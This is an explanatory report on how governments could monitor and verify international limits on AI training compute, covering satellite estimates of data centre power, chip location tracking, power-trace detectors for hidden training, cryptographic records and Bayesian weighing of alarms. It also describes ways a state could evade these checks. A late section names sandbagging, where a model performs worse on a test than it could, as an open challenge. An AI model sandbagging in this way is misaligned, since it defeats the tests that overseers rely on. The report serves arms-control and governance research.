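Epoch AI knows the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model's estimates were nearly perfect in both. Where Epoch AI had some other reference, such as a power figure based on a known number of chips, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. These checks probably overstate the model's accuracy somewhat, because the errors were larger at first and Epoch AI used the same reference data to tune the model. A further analysis suggests that 80 percent of the model's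 estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the estimate of 170 megawatts at Hohhot, that gives an 80 percent range of roughly 120 to 240 megawatts.

Analysts also need to know whether a building is in use. At Hohhot they looked for coloured smudges on the cooling fans, which appear when the blades are spinning because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. They also noted water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside.

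Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of Epoch AI's work on the site, reports that the cooling at four buildings, three of them already operating, implied a capacity of 286 megawatts. The substation suggested 304 megawatts and the backup generators 230, so the three methods agree fairly well. But Epoch AI also assumes that only about 76 percent of the racks hold equipment, a figure reported for the surrounding district. That lowers the cooling estimate to 217 megawatts, almost exactly what Epoch AI expects the four buildings to use. Full racks would hold about a third more chips, and the cooling equipment might look much the same.

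Analysts can make larger mistakes when they misidentify equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious outside fans, so the cooling model doesn't cover them.

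Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images had limited value for tracking the spread of computing power, because they reveal little about the number of chips, their type or how much power they consume. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellites cannot see the chips, but thinks the images are good enough to estimate capacity broadly and to check companies' claims. It reports that Epoch AI calculated a range of 200 to 500 megawatts for xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, which has a published capacity of 300 megawatts. A defence planner could learn from that range what sort of facility this is, but not much more.

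Satellite images are most useful during construction. In April 2025 Khazna, a company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had completed the steel structures of a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman. A satellite image from earlier that month showed that the builders had not finished the foundations, and the steelwork seems to have neared completion only around August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but a government relying on the press release would have misjudged the site's progress by months. In October 2024 Khazna had expected the site to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but the April announcement gave December 2026 for the first phase.

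Finding an unknown data centre is harder than following a known one. The Federation thinks satellite images are poorly suited to searching from scratch. Epoch AI has had some success when it had a hint of where to look. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts recognised the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. In the United States, they can often follow up with building and air-quality permits, which local governments publish. Permits are much harder to get in some other countries, so the estimates may be weakest for the countries where a foreign government most needs them.

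Public tracking has expanded quickly. Epoch AI's directory began in November 2025 with 13 American sites and now covers 96 in several countries, with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. Tracking can also correct a misleading impression of a rival. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the Hohhot site at just 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

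### Electricity and heat

Electricity consumption shows how much of the capacity implied by a data centre's cooling equipment is in use. Epoch AI says that large AI data centres use 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a government could get consumption data through espionage or from devices that measure activity on the grid, then use it to estimate the number of computing operations. Economists have similarly questioned China's growth figures by comparing them with its energy consumption.

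How much computing a data centre gets from its electricity depends on its chips. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has more power than Colossus 2, at 1,037 megawatts against 946, but about a quarter less computing capacity. The difference is greater for Chinese hardware. Xataka cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing as China's with the same electricity. An observer who measured the power correctly but was wrong about the chips could therefore misjudge computing capacity by a factor of 2.5. Wasil and colleagues expect coarse energy readings to catch only large violations of a limit.

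Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful about infrared images, because the heat from a large computing facility is hard to hide. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to see whether a data centre is operating. But flying a drone near a site is much harder in Inner Mongolia than in Texas, and Epoch AI's record with ordinary satellite images is weak evidence of how well infrared would work from space.

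### What insiders can add

People who work on a project can reveal what outsiders cannot see, including its purpose. In September 2026, unnamed sources said that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre it was building in Inner Mongolia. According to TechNode (2026), they also said that DeepSeek intended to use the chips for inference and had no current plans to train models on them. Photographs of the building could not have shown how DeepSeek intended to use the chips. But outsiders cannot easily check what unnamed people say, and DeepSeek could change its plans after installing the chips.

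Governments can encourage insiders to come forward. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Three whistleblowers received $83 million for helping bring about a $415 million settlement with the bank Merrill Lynch in 2016. American law protects these whistleblowers, but an engineer on a secret project in a rival state would be taking a far greater risk, and the state could try to stop its staff from contacting foreigners. Inspectors could help by interviewing employees regularly, but they would need the state's consent.

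### Locating chips after they are sold

A shipping record goes out of date as soon as someone moves the chip. Location tracking would let a manufacturer or government check later where the chip is. In Scher and Thiergart's version, servers around the world message the chip and time its response. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. In practice it must be closer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never nearer. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is in roughly the right region without giving its exact address.

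The chip identifies itself with a secret digital key. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, which Scher and Thiergart regard as the main security problem.

Wasil and colleagues do not count location tracking as a unilateral method, because it needs an agreement with hardware manufacturers, but it is a borderline case. The United States could require Nvidia to build tracking into its chips without asking China, just as it can use satellites without asking. But the chip sits in a building that someone else controls, and its owner can disconnect it. Tracking can also serve as either verification or monitoring. If a buyer has promised not to resell a chip, tracking verifies that promise. If the buyer's government has promised nothing, the same data is monitoring for anyone studying that country's computing power.

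American policy moved towards tracking chips in 2025. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress that May, would require location verification on export-controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the same idea. Reuters reported in December that Nvidia had built optional location verification software, which would be available first on its Blackwell chips. Optional software can help a cloud company keep track of its own equipment, but a smuggler would not install it.

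China has no veto over such monitoring, but it can respond. In July 2025, amid American calls for tracking, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip. If Chinese companies stop buying American chips for fear of being tracked, the United States will learn less about what they have. Tracking Nvidia's products would also reveal nothing about a site like Hohhot, which uses Huawei chips.

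### The calculations inside

Except for insiders, these methods reveal much more about chips, buildings and power than about what the chips are calculating. Harack and colleagues therefore see only limited use for unilateral methods in checking rules about computation. The same chips and cooling equipment can be used to train a model in the morning and serve customers in the afternoon. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to distinguish these activities using power readings if a well-resourced state were trying to mislead the verifier, even if the verifier had access to the data centre. Cooperative checks on the calculations themselves might be more effective.

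Smaller sites make monitoring without an agreement harder. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic starting point, that developers will be able to train large models across many separate data centres with little loss of efficiency. Scher and Thiergart worry about groups of sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. The computing equipment at Hohhot needs about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so 5,000 similar chips would need about 7.5 megawatts. Epoch AI warns that it may already be missing many sites below 100 megawatts.

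This is why Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and each chip counts towards the national total wherever its owner puts it. Spreading chips across many sites therefore interferes less with estimating how many a country owns than with finding them all. But as the figures for China show, an estimate of the national total can easily be wrong by a million H100-equivalents or more, which is many times the capacity of the Hohhot site.

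More efficient algorithms cause a different problem, because they increase what a data centre of a given size can do. Suppose developers learned to train a certain kind of model with a third of the computation. A data centre one-third the size of the Hohhot site could then do in the same time what had previously needed the whole site. Even if Epoch AI's figures for both sites were accurate, a government that had been watching for 170-megawatt sites would now have to watch for 57-megawatt ones, which are more numerous and harder to find.

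## The case for verifying specific commitments

Some governments might accept limits on their own AI development if they could be sure their rivals were keeping to the same limits. When an interviewer asked JD Vance, the American vice-president, about pausing dangerous AI development in 2025, he said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) quotes his answer and describes equipment that could help check whether a rival had paused.

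Harack and colleagues compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states would both rather hold back than race, but each would do best by racing while the other held back, and worst by holding back alone. If neither can see what the other is doing, each is better off racing, whatever the other does, and they end up in a race neither wanted. Verification changes this because a state that discovers a breach in time can start racing too, so the other state gains much less by cheating.

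Harack and colleagues point out that new ways of checking missiles widened the options for arms control late in the Cold War and eventually helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. By contrast, a robust agreement about building cyber weapons is infeasible because states can develop and store them in secret. States do sometimes sign unverifiable agreements, such as the Moscow Treaty, but neither side had much to gain by evading that one. A state might gain a great deal by secretly breaking a limit on AI.

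Like warhead inspections, checks on AI commitments don't have to catch every breach to be worth having. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) uses the idea of a "covert adversary" from cryptography, meaning someone who will exploit any gap in the checks but will comply if getting caught is likely enough.

### A claim that someone can check

In an agreement between the United States and China, each government would be both a prover and a verifier. The prover's job is harder because most limits on AI require it to show that something did not happen. An inspector who sees one chip serving customers learns nothing about the other chips, or about what the same chip does an hour later. The usual solution, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, is to account for nearly all of the chips' time and then argue that the remainder is too small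 for a violation.

Verification only works if both sides know what would count as a violation. A promise to "develop AI responsibly" sets no standard to check the evidence against, so two governments could examine the same records in good faith and disagree about whether it had been broken. A promise not to conduct any training run above 10^26 operations at named sites is much easier to verify, because the verifier knows which buildings to look at, what to count and what number would be too high.

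Even that promise needs definitions. An American executive order once required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), Nvidia's older A100 chip can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations a second, or 624 trillion 8-bit integer operations. A limit that counted only floating-point operations would leave out the faster integer operations. The parties would also have to agree whether to count every operation the chips perform or only those the algorithm requires, and when two runs count as one.

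Negotiators can often replace a vague promise with a precise one. For example, Baker and colleagues describe a rule that developers must test new frontier models for how much they increase access to weapons of mass destruction, and must deal with any unmanageable risk before they deploy the model widely. A verifier could check whether the developer ran the agreed tests on the right model and what the results were. But even a precise promise can't be verified if nobody knows how to measure what it covers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even developers cannot reliably verify the inner workings of their own models, so nobody could currently check a promise that a model has no hidden goals.

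### From declaration to record

Suppose two states have promised not to do any training run above 10^26 operations at their declared sites, and one of those sites has 50,000 A100 chips. The prover first declares the chips and what they did, including any training run and the number of operations it used. Inspectors can count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave.

Under the declaration, the site has about 36.5 million chip-hours a month. At 312 trillion operations a second per chip, a forbidden run of 10^26 operations would take at least 89 million chip-hours. If the verifier can confirm how the prover used 80 percent of the site's time, 7.3 million chip-hours a month remain unexplained, and a forbidden run would need at least a year of them. But ten such sites working together could finish in under six weeks, and 8-bit arithmetic could halve that time. The verifier therefore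 has to add up the unexplained time across all the sites and assume that the prover has no other chips elsewhere. Measurements inside declared data centres can't test that assumption, so the verifier would need to track chips from the factory and use unilateral means.

The prover then locks in a record of the work with a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from that record. The string does not reveal the record, and changing the record even slightly would give a different string. The prover can therefore hand over the string first, reveal the record later and show that the record is unchanged.

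Cankaya and colleagues propose calculating these strings from all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. Their design puts a device on every external cable and scrubs the parts of each message where the prover could hide information, such as the exact timing and the freely chosen numbers in the header. It replaces those numbers with random ones that the two sides generate together. The verifier receives only the strings. A passive optical splitter sends the prover a copy of everything the verifier gets, so the prover can confirm that nothing else leaks. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other built.

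The record prevents the prover from changing its account later, but that account could be false from the start. The design also depends on every cable passing through a device and on nobody having hidden a transmitter in the building. It wouldn't directly prevent a secret training run, but it is meant to make it infeasible to send the resulting model out through the cables unnoticed. The design is only a specification so far, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months.

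### Comparing the record with measurements

The verifier now needs evidence that does not come from the prover's own software, and the chip's power draw is an obvious candidate. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded five-second samples while the chip ran seventeen openly released language models and twenty-five other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training was recognisable mainly because the chip periodically pauses to update the model's weights, which it never does during inference.

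Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, and tested whether a classifier trained on three of the disguises could catch the one left out. It did so at least 99 percent of the time for every disguise except one, which mixes brief updates to a small part of the model into a stream of ordinary inference. The classifier caught that disguise between 48 and 88 percent of the time, and at least 98 percent once they added a rule to detect the dip in power during an update. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent compared with openly training the whole model, which helps the verifier because a slower run needs more unexplained chip-hours.

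Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took a different approach on the same type of chip. He trained a detector only on the declared work and had it flag anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

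The test is weak evidence of the false-alarm rate in a busy data centre, because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of those 8.8 hours. Even if the rate held, 10,000 chips with a detector each would produce more than a thousand false alarms an hour, and inspectors would need some way of combining them. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

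The more serious weakness is that the detector learns from recordings of honest work. Kimpson found that including ninety seconds of training in the half-hour of recordings used to set the alarm threshold made the detector miss one kind of hidden training. The detector raised no alarms during declared work, so the verifier would have had no obvious sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to be present when the prover makes the recordings and regularly test the detector with training runs of their own.

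Recognising the type of work is easier than measuring the amount. Kimpson, Baker and Graham worked out how much computation a prover could hide from a perfect power meter. The energy part of their argument comes down to one inequality:

hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty about the energy of declared work + uncertainty about overhead energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation

A 16-bit operation on an A100 was found to use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending largely on the numbers being multiplied. A hidden 8-bit operation can use as little as 0.51. If the verifier must allow for high-energy declared operations and the prover runs low-energy ones, each declared operation frees enough energy for about two hidden ones. The prover also needs free time on the chip, so it can hide the most work when declared work takes up about 42 percent of capacity. It might then hide 1.16 times as many operations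 as the chip could run at 16 bits in the whole period, because 8-bit operations run twice as fast and 58 percent of the time is free.

The 1.16 figure is a deliberately cautious upper bound, since a real chip may not reach all the worst-case conditions at once. But Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of capacity, so a power meter alone would do little to enforce a limit on operations. When they let the verifier re-run the declared work under known conditions and added further restrictions, the bound fell to 0.059, or about 6 percent of capacity.

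All these experiments used individual chips, and Kimpson's test model was tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). A frontier training run uses thousands of chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same three researchers, describes a detector that tracks the regular rhythm of training steps in a whole data centre's power use. It could pick out training hidden in declared inference, but only in a simulation.

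### Re-running a sample

The verifier next picks some records at random and asks the prover to reveal the data behind them. A facility that both sides trust checks that the data match the locked-in strings and repeats the calculation. If the outputs agree, the declared work was real. The facility can also estimate how long the work should have taken, which matters because a prover could claim that one hour of inference took two and use the extra hour for something else.

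Re-running takes far less computing power than one might expect, because the verifier needs to check only a sample of the records. The odds of detecting cheating are calculated as they were for New START's warhead inspections, but a verifier can check thousands of records instead of ten missiles a year. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 samples would give a 96 percent chance of catching a prover who misreported one record in a thousand, regardless of the total number of records. The result depends on how the parties divide work into records, since a cheat who could fit a training run into a few of them would probably escape detection.

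Until recently it wasn't clear that a verifier could expect an exact match. Chips round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and the same AI model can give slightly different outputs from one run to the next. If verifiers have to accept near-matches, a prover can use that tolerance to hide messages or extra work. Cankaya found that the differences are mostly predictable. With the same type of chip, the same software and the same number of requests processed together, inference was identical to the last bit, except for some compressed models whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. He also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced the outputs of several generations of Nvidia chips, so the verifier may not need identical hardware.

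Cankaya tested inference, not training, but the test is still useful for verifying a limit on training, because a prover would have to show that most of its chips were busy with inference. For a declared training run, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a method in which the prover saves copies of the model at intervals, along with a list of the data used. The verifier can then replay the training from one copy and check whether it produces a later one. Baker and colleagues note that verifiers still need a way to spot code and data that a prover has designed to pass such partial replays.

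The facility is the hardest part to supply because the parties would have to build, maintain and secure it together, as Harack and colleagues propose. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

### Reporting the result

In the last step, the facility runs the agreed test and reports whether the claim held. Here it would add up the operations in each declared run, calculate how much chip time remained unexplained, and report "yes" or "no". The verifier would not learn what the models were for or how they worked. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that this improves on human inspectors, who remember what they see. Both sides can read every line of a program beforehand and confirm that it keeps and transmits only the result.

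A short answer is useful only if the program tests what the two sides agreed, so both have to be satisfied that it does. They also have to decide what happens when the result is ambiguous. A strict yes-or-no system leaves no room for the explanations that diplomats exchange in a treaty commission, so the parties might want people to handle ambiguous cases.

A version of this step already works between organisations willing to cooperate. Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one of them. The demonstration relied on a family of technologies that includes confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that protects data while the chip is processing it. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would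 not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. The UN Scientific Advisory Board has the same reservation.

### Which agreements states could verify

A limit on training runs is only one kind of agreement. Harack and colleagues consider five families and judge whether states could verify examples of each today, and whether they could after five years of serious effort.

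| Family | Example | Today | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Working towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
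| Regulate | Rules on data centre computations | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits arise because a state that gives away chips or knowledge must accept some risk of misuse. Pooling is easier because a joint institution normally lets its members see how it uses their contributions. The European Coal and Steel Community did this for industries central to its members' security. Weapons are the hardest to verify because they move around and few armies would let a rival examine their software.

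The most important change in the table is from "no" to "yes" for computations in data centres. Harack and colleagues base this change mainly on equipment that sits outside the AI chip. They think engineers could design and install it within perhaps several months of focused work. Building new checks into the chips themselves would take years, and rivals might never trust them, because nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. The verdict is a judgement deliberately based on pessimistic assumptions, but much of the equipment still has to pass a test at scale. It also depends on governments deciding to make the effort.

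### Six approaches and how they overlap

Baker and colleagues worry less about finding the best method than about what happens when one fails. They describe six largely independent approaches, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

- security features inside the AI chips, which could log what the chips do
- taps on the network connections between chips
- sensors that measure things like power, combined with re-running part of the work
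- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The approaches support each other because they have different weaknesses. A state that suspects an American company of planting a back door in its chips can still rely on a power meter that both sides have inspected. A prover that fools the meter probably needs help from engineers, one of whom might reveal the deception. If each approach had an even chance of missing a violation and the chances were independent, all six would miss it less than 2 percent of the time.

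In practice, the verification approaches would not be fully independent. The taps and the sensors both need a trusted facility to analyse their data, so a spy inside that facility could undermine both. None of the equipment-based approaches works on a data centre that nobody has declared or found. A loyal workforce would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

Some of the approaches are also closer to being ready than others. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, although their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, including various ways to cheat, but they expect that a state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress on them.

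### Inspectors in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of research, but that more access can often make up for missing technology and let verification start sooner. If a chip cannot securely report its own location, an inspector can go and look at it. If a verifier cannot interpret a site's power use from outside, temporary access to the code would give it labelled examples to learn from. MIRI says that states could begin physical inspections almost immediately.

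One of the more promising ideas combines inspection with fairly simple equipment. Chips training a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a chip answering questions sends out only text. The parties could therefore let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely but restrict each group's connection to the outside. Customers would hardly notice, but large training runs across many groups would become very inefficient. Inspectors would check the cables without needing to see any code.

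This makes verification more feasible in the near term but harder for governments to accept. The less mature the technology, the more a government has to let foreigners into its data centres, and some governments will refuse.

### How ready the technology is

The UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted experts on building verification into AI hardware so that rival states could rely on it. The most optimistic estimated that production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

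Baker, Harack and Scher, who were lead authors on the three studies above, all took part in the roundtable behind the brief. The studies also share some authors. Scher and Miles Brundage both contributed to Harack's, and Brundage co-wrote Baker's. The studies' broad agreement that verification is achievable is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be, and the Board's range is probably a better guide to how uncertain the whole field is.

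Some of the disagreement may come from treating different devices as one technology. The Board thinks existing chips could already support some verification, tamper-detecting power meters could be added to others, and sophisticated checks built into new chips would take a few years. A power meter that reports tampering is a modest engineering project, but a chip that can prove exactly what it calculated, even while in the hands of a state that wants to deceive, may well be infeasible.

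The experiments of 2026 make the optimistic view more credible for equipment outside the chip. They show that power measurements can reveal disguised training on one chip, and that most inference can be re-run exactly. They provide almost no evidence on whether a well-funded state could defeat a complete system, because nobody has built one. Some parts do not exist even as prototypes, including, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, mechanisms that would require cryptographic approval from several parties before a training run could start. Such mechanisms would also need a rule for what happens when a party does not respond.

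### Whether a compute limit tracks danger

Even if all of this worked, a critic could object that the number of operations in a training run is a poor measure of how dangerous the resulting model is. Developers can also make a model more capable by using better algorithms, improving it after its main training run, or letting it compute for longer when it answers. A state could therefore keep every run within the limit and still build a model that alarms its rivals.

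Advocates largely concede this. MIRI calls training compute "a useful, though imperfect, proxy" for capability, useful because the most capable models tend to come from the largest runs. Scher and Thiergart would prefer an agreement that allowed development only with a sound argument that it was safe. They used a compute threshold for their study because they think the field doesn't yet understand AI safety well enough to design checks for such an agreement. They also accept that future agreements may have to cover what happens after the main training run.

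The parties can lower the threshold as algorithms improve. This works for a while, but each reduction brings smaller data centres under the rules and adds to the work of checking compliance.

Baker and colleagues reply more convincingly that most of the system does not depend on the threshold. Whatever the rule, the verifier's main task is to establish which models, data and code the prover used. Once it can do that, the parties can test the models directly and limit their capabilities. A protected area of the chip could confirm that the model under test was the one in use, so that the prover could not substitute a weaker one.

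But direct tests also have problems. MIRI says that in 2026 AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. Harack and colleagues also list sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could, as an open challenge. For now, negotiators would have to choose between compute, which they can count but which tracks danger only loosely, and capabilities, which matter more but are hard to measure. There is some risk that they will choose compute mainly because it is easy to check.

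### Compliance with a poor rule

The same difficulty applies to any rule. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier could establish beyond doubt that a model used fewer than a given number of operations, or scored below a given level on a test, without anyone knowing whether this made the world safer. They treat designing good rules as a separate problem. A prover can also exploit a poor rule deliberately. Harack notes that a developer who knows exactly what a test contains can train a model to pass it while defeating its purpose, and suggests that the verifier keep part of the test secret.

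Verifying compliance is useful even when the rule is poor. If a dangerous system appears and nobody can verify anything, each side will suspect the other of cheating. If records show that both sides complied, they will know the rule itself has to change. Arms control has worked this way before, when New START replaced START's rule for counting warheads.

The comparison with missiles is only partly encouraging, because missiles changed slowly enough for negotiators to keep up. AI is changing much faster, so a rule could become obsolete before the parties finish installing the equipment to check it. Governments might also pay less attention to activities the rule doesn't cover because a rival has passed every inspection.

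## One data centre examined both ways

Suppose satellite images show a new data centre in a rival country that has promised not to carry out any training run above 10^26 FLOP. Analysts estimate from the site's cooling equipment that it has 100 megawatts (MW) of power for computing. Another government could learn a great deal from that estimate about what the site can do, but very little about whether the rival has kept its promise.

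### What the site could do

Analysts can turn power into computing capacity in three steps:

- Number of chips: 100,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts per chip ≈ 71,000
- Operations per second: 71,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.9 × 10^19
- Time to reach the threshold: 10^26 ÷ (2.9 × 10^19) ≈ 3.5 million seconds, or about 40 days

The 1.4 kilowatts per chip include the chip's share of its server's power. Scher and Thiergart similarly estimate from an Nvidia datasheet that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kilowatts each. The other two inputs are assumptions, namely a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second per chip and a utilisation of 40 percent, meaning that a training run achieves 40 percent of that peak. All the results are therefore illustrative.

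The true time could easily differ from the estimate by weeks. Epoch AI's error factor of 1.4 gives an 80 percent range of 71 to 140 MW for the site, so the run would take between 29 and 57 days. If utilisation could also range from 30 to 50 percent, the run could take from 23 to 76 days.

The choice of threshold matters much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set a strict limit on the size of a training run. The limit is 10^24 FLOP in one proposal, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two.

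| Limit on a training run | Time the 100 MW site would need to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 10 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 40 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 13 months |

These times show what the site could do if its owner devoted it to a single run, not what it did. In a year of continuous training, the site could perform about 9 × 10^26 operations. One owner might use it to train ten models in a row, each with 8 × 10^25 operations, and comply with the limit every time. Another might do a single run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which takes about six weeks, and then leave the chips idle. The second owner would exceed the limit with about a seventh of the computing the first used. Wasil and colleagues suggest converting energy use to operations, but even a perfect conversion would make the compliant owner look worse.

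A capacity estimate can sometimes clear a site. Twenty days after opening, the site could not have completed a run of 10^26 operations by itself, even under the most favourable of the assumptions above. After that, the estimate can't rule out a violation. To rule one out over a full year, the owner would have to account for nearly 90 percent of the chip time, so that too little remained for a forbidden run.

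### A quantity and a limit

Let X be the quantity that an agreement limits, and T the limit. Monitoring estimates X and gives an error range. Verification checks only whether X is greater than T.

Suppose, for example, that an agreement caps the size of a site at 110 MW. The best estimate of 100 MW is below the cap, but the range of 71 to 140 MW falls on both sides of it. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 36 percent chance that the site is over the cap. Reducing the error factor from 1.4 to 1.2 would only lower that chance to about 25 percent. If the cap were 200 MW, the chance of a violation would be about 0.4 percent even with the original error factor, and most governments would accept that.

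An estimate may be precise enough to check compliance with one treaty but not another. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare also set a strict limit on processing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 operations a second. If these limits refer to peak speed, the figure to compare with them is the site's estimated 7.1 × 10^19, with a range from 5.1 × 10^19 to 10^20. The whole range is above the lower limit, and its top just reaches the higher one. American analysts had the same difficulty with Russia's warhead total in 2024.

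Verification has the opposite weakness. Suppose inspectors establish beyond doubt that no training run at the site exceeded 10^26 operations. The largest run could have used 10^23 operations or 9.9 × 10^25, nearly a thousand times as many. A military planner who wants to predict the capability of the rival's next model would learn only an upper bound on the size of these runs.

The inspectors' finding is also tied to the limit they were checking. The Congressional Research Service warns that monitoring arrangements tailored to one agreement may be neither useful nor necessary for another. If the two governments later lowered their threshold to 10^25, the old finding of "below 10^26" would not show whether past runs were below the new limit. An estimate of each run's size, even a rough one, could be compared with any limit.

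### From an alarm to a judgement

Evidence about a violation usually comes from imperfect sensors, so a government has to decide how much one result should change its mind. The standard method is Bayes' rule, which combines how likely a violation seemed before the evidence arrived with how much better the evidence fits a violation than compliance.

Imagine 1,000 data centres like the 100 MW site, and suppose that 5 percent of them break the limit. That makes 50 violators and 950 sites that comply. A check raises an alarm at 90 percent of the violators and, by mistake, at 10 percent of the others. It therefore produces 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. Out of 140 alarms, 45 are correct, so the chance that a site with an alarm is a violator is:

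(0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 32 percent

The answer is much lower than the figure close to 90 percent that many people expect. There are nineteen honest sites for every violator, so even a small error rate among the honest sites produces many false alarms.

Now suppose the 140 sites that set off the first check undergo a second one with the same error rates. The second check raises an alarm at 90 percent of the 45 violators, or about 40, and at 10 percent of the 95 honest sites, or between 9 and 10. The chance of a violation after two alarms is about 81 percent. If the first check raises no alarm, the chance falls to about 0.6 percent, because only 5 of those 860 sites are violators.

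The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds of a violation start at 1 to 19. Each alarm is nine times as likely at a violator as at an honest site, so it multiplies the odds by nine, to 9 to 19 after the first alarm and 81 to 19 after the second.

These error rates are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real AI data centre whose operators were trying to deceive. But they show why one alarm should rarely lead straight to an accusation. At 32 percent, a violation is still less likely than not. Baker and colleagues list responses suited to this uncertainty, beginning with a request for clarification. A government could then move to a focused investigation or a more intrusive check of one activity, and after that demand a temporary pause of the computing cluster or impose a partial penalty.

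### When two alarms are worth less than two

The 81 percent figure assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that an honest site that sets off the first check is no more likely than any other honest site to set off the second. Real checks often share a cause of error. For example, an unusual but legal type of computing might set off false alarms from both a power meter and a temperature sensor.

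Suppose the second check repeats the first check's result half the time and works independently the other half. Among the sites that set off the first alarm, the second alarm would then go off at 95 percent of the violators and 55 percent of the honest sites. Two alarms would raise the chance of a violation to only 45 percent. If the second check always repeated the first, the chance would stay at 32 percent.

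A lack of alerts can be misleading for the same reason. A state that has fooled one sensor may also have fooled another that works in a similar way, so two sensors that detect nothing are less reassuring than they seem.

Analysts need evidence to set the starting figure of 5 percent, and providing it is one of the main ways monitoring contributes to verification. If satellite images show that the site opened only a few days ago and has few chips installed, analysts might put the chance of a violation at 0.5 percent before the check. If they have evidence that the country bought many more chips than its declared sites hold, they might start at 30 percent.

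| Chance of a violation before the check | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 0.06% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 79% | 4.5% |

An alarm from the same sensor is probably false in the first row and probably correct in the third. After a clean result, suspicion in the third row is still about as high as it was in the second row before anyone checked. Two governments can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from identical inspection results if they began with different knowledge of the country.

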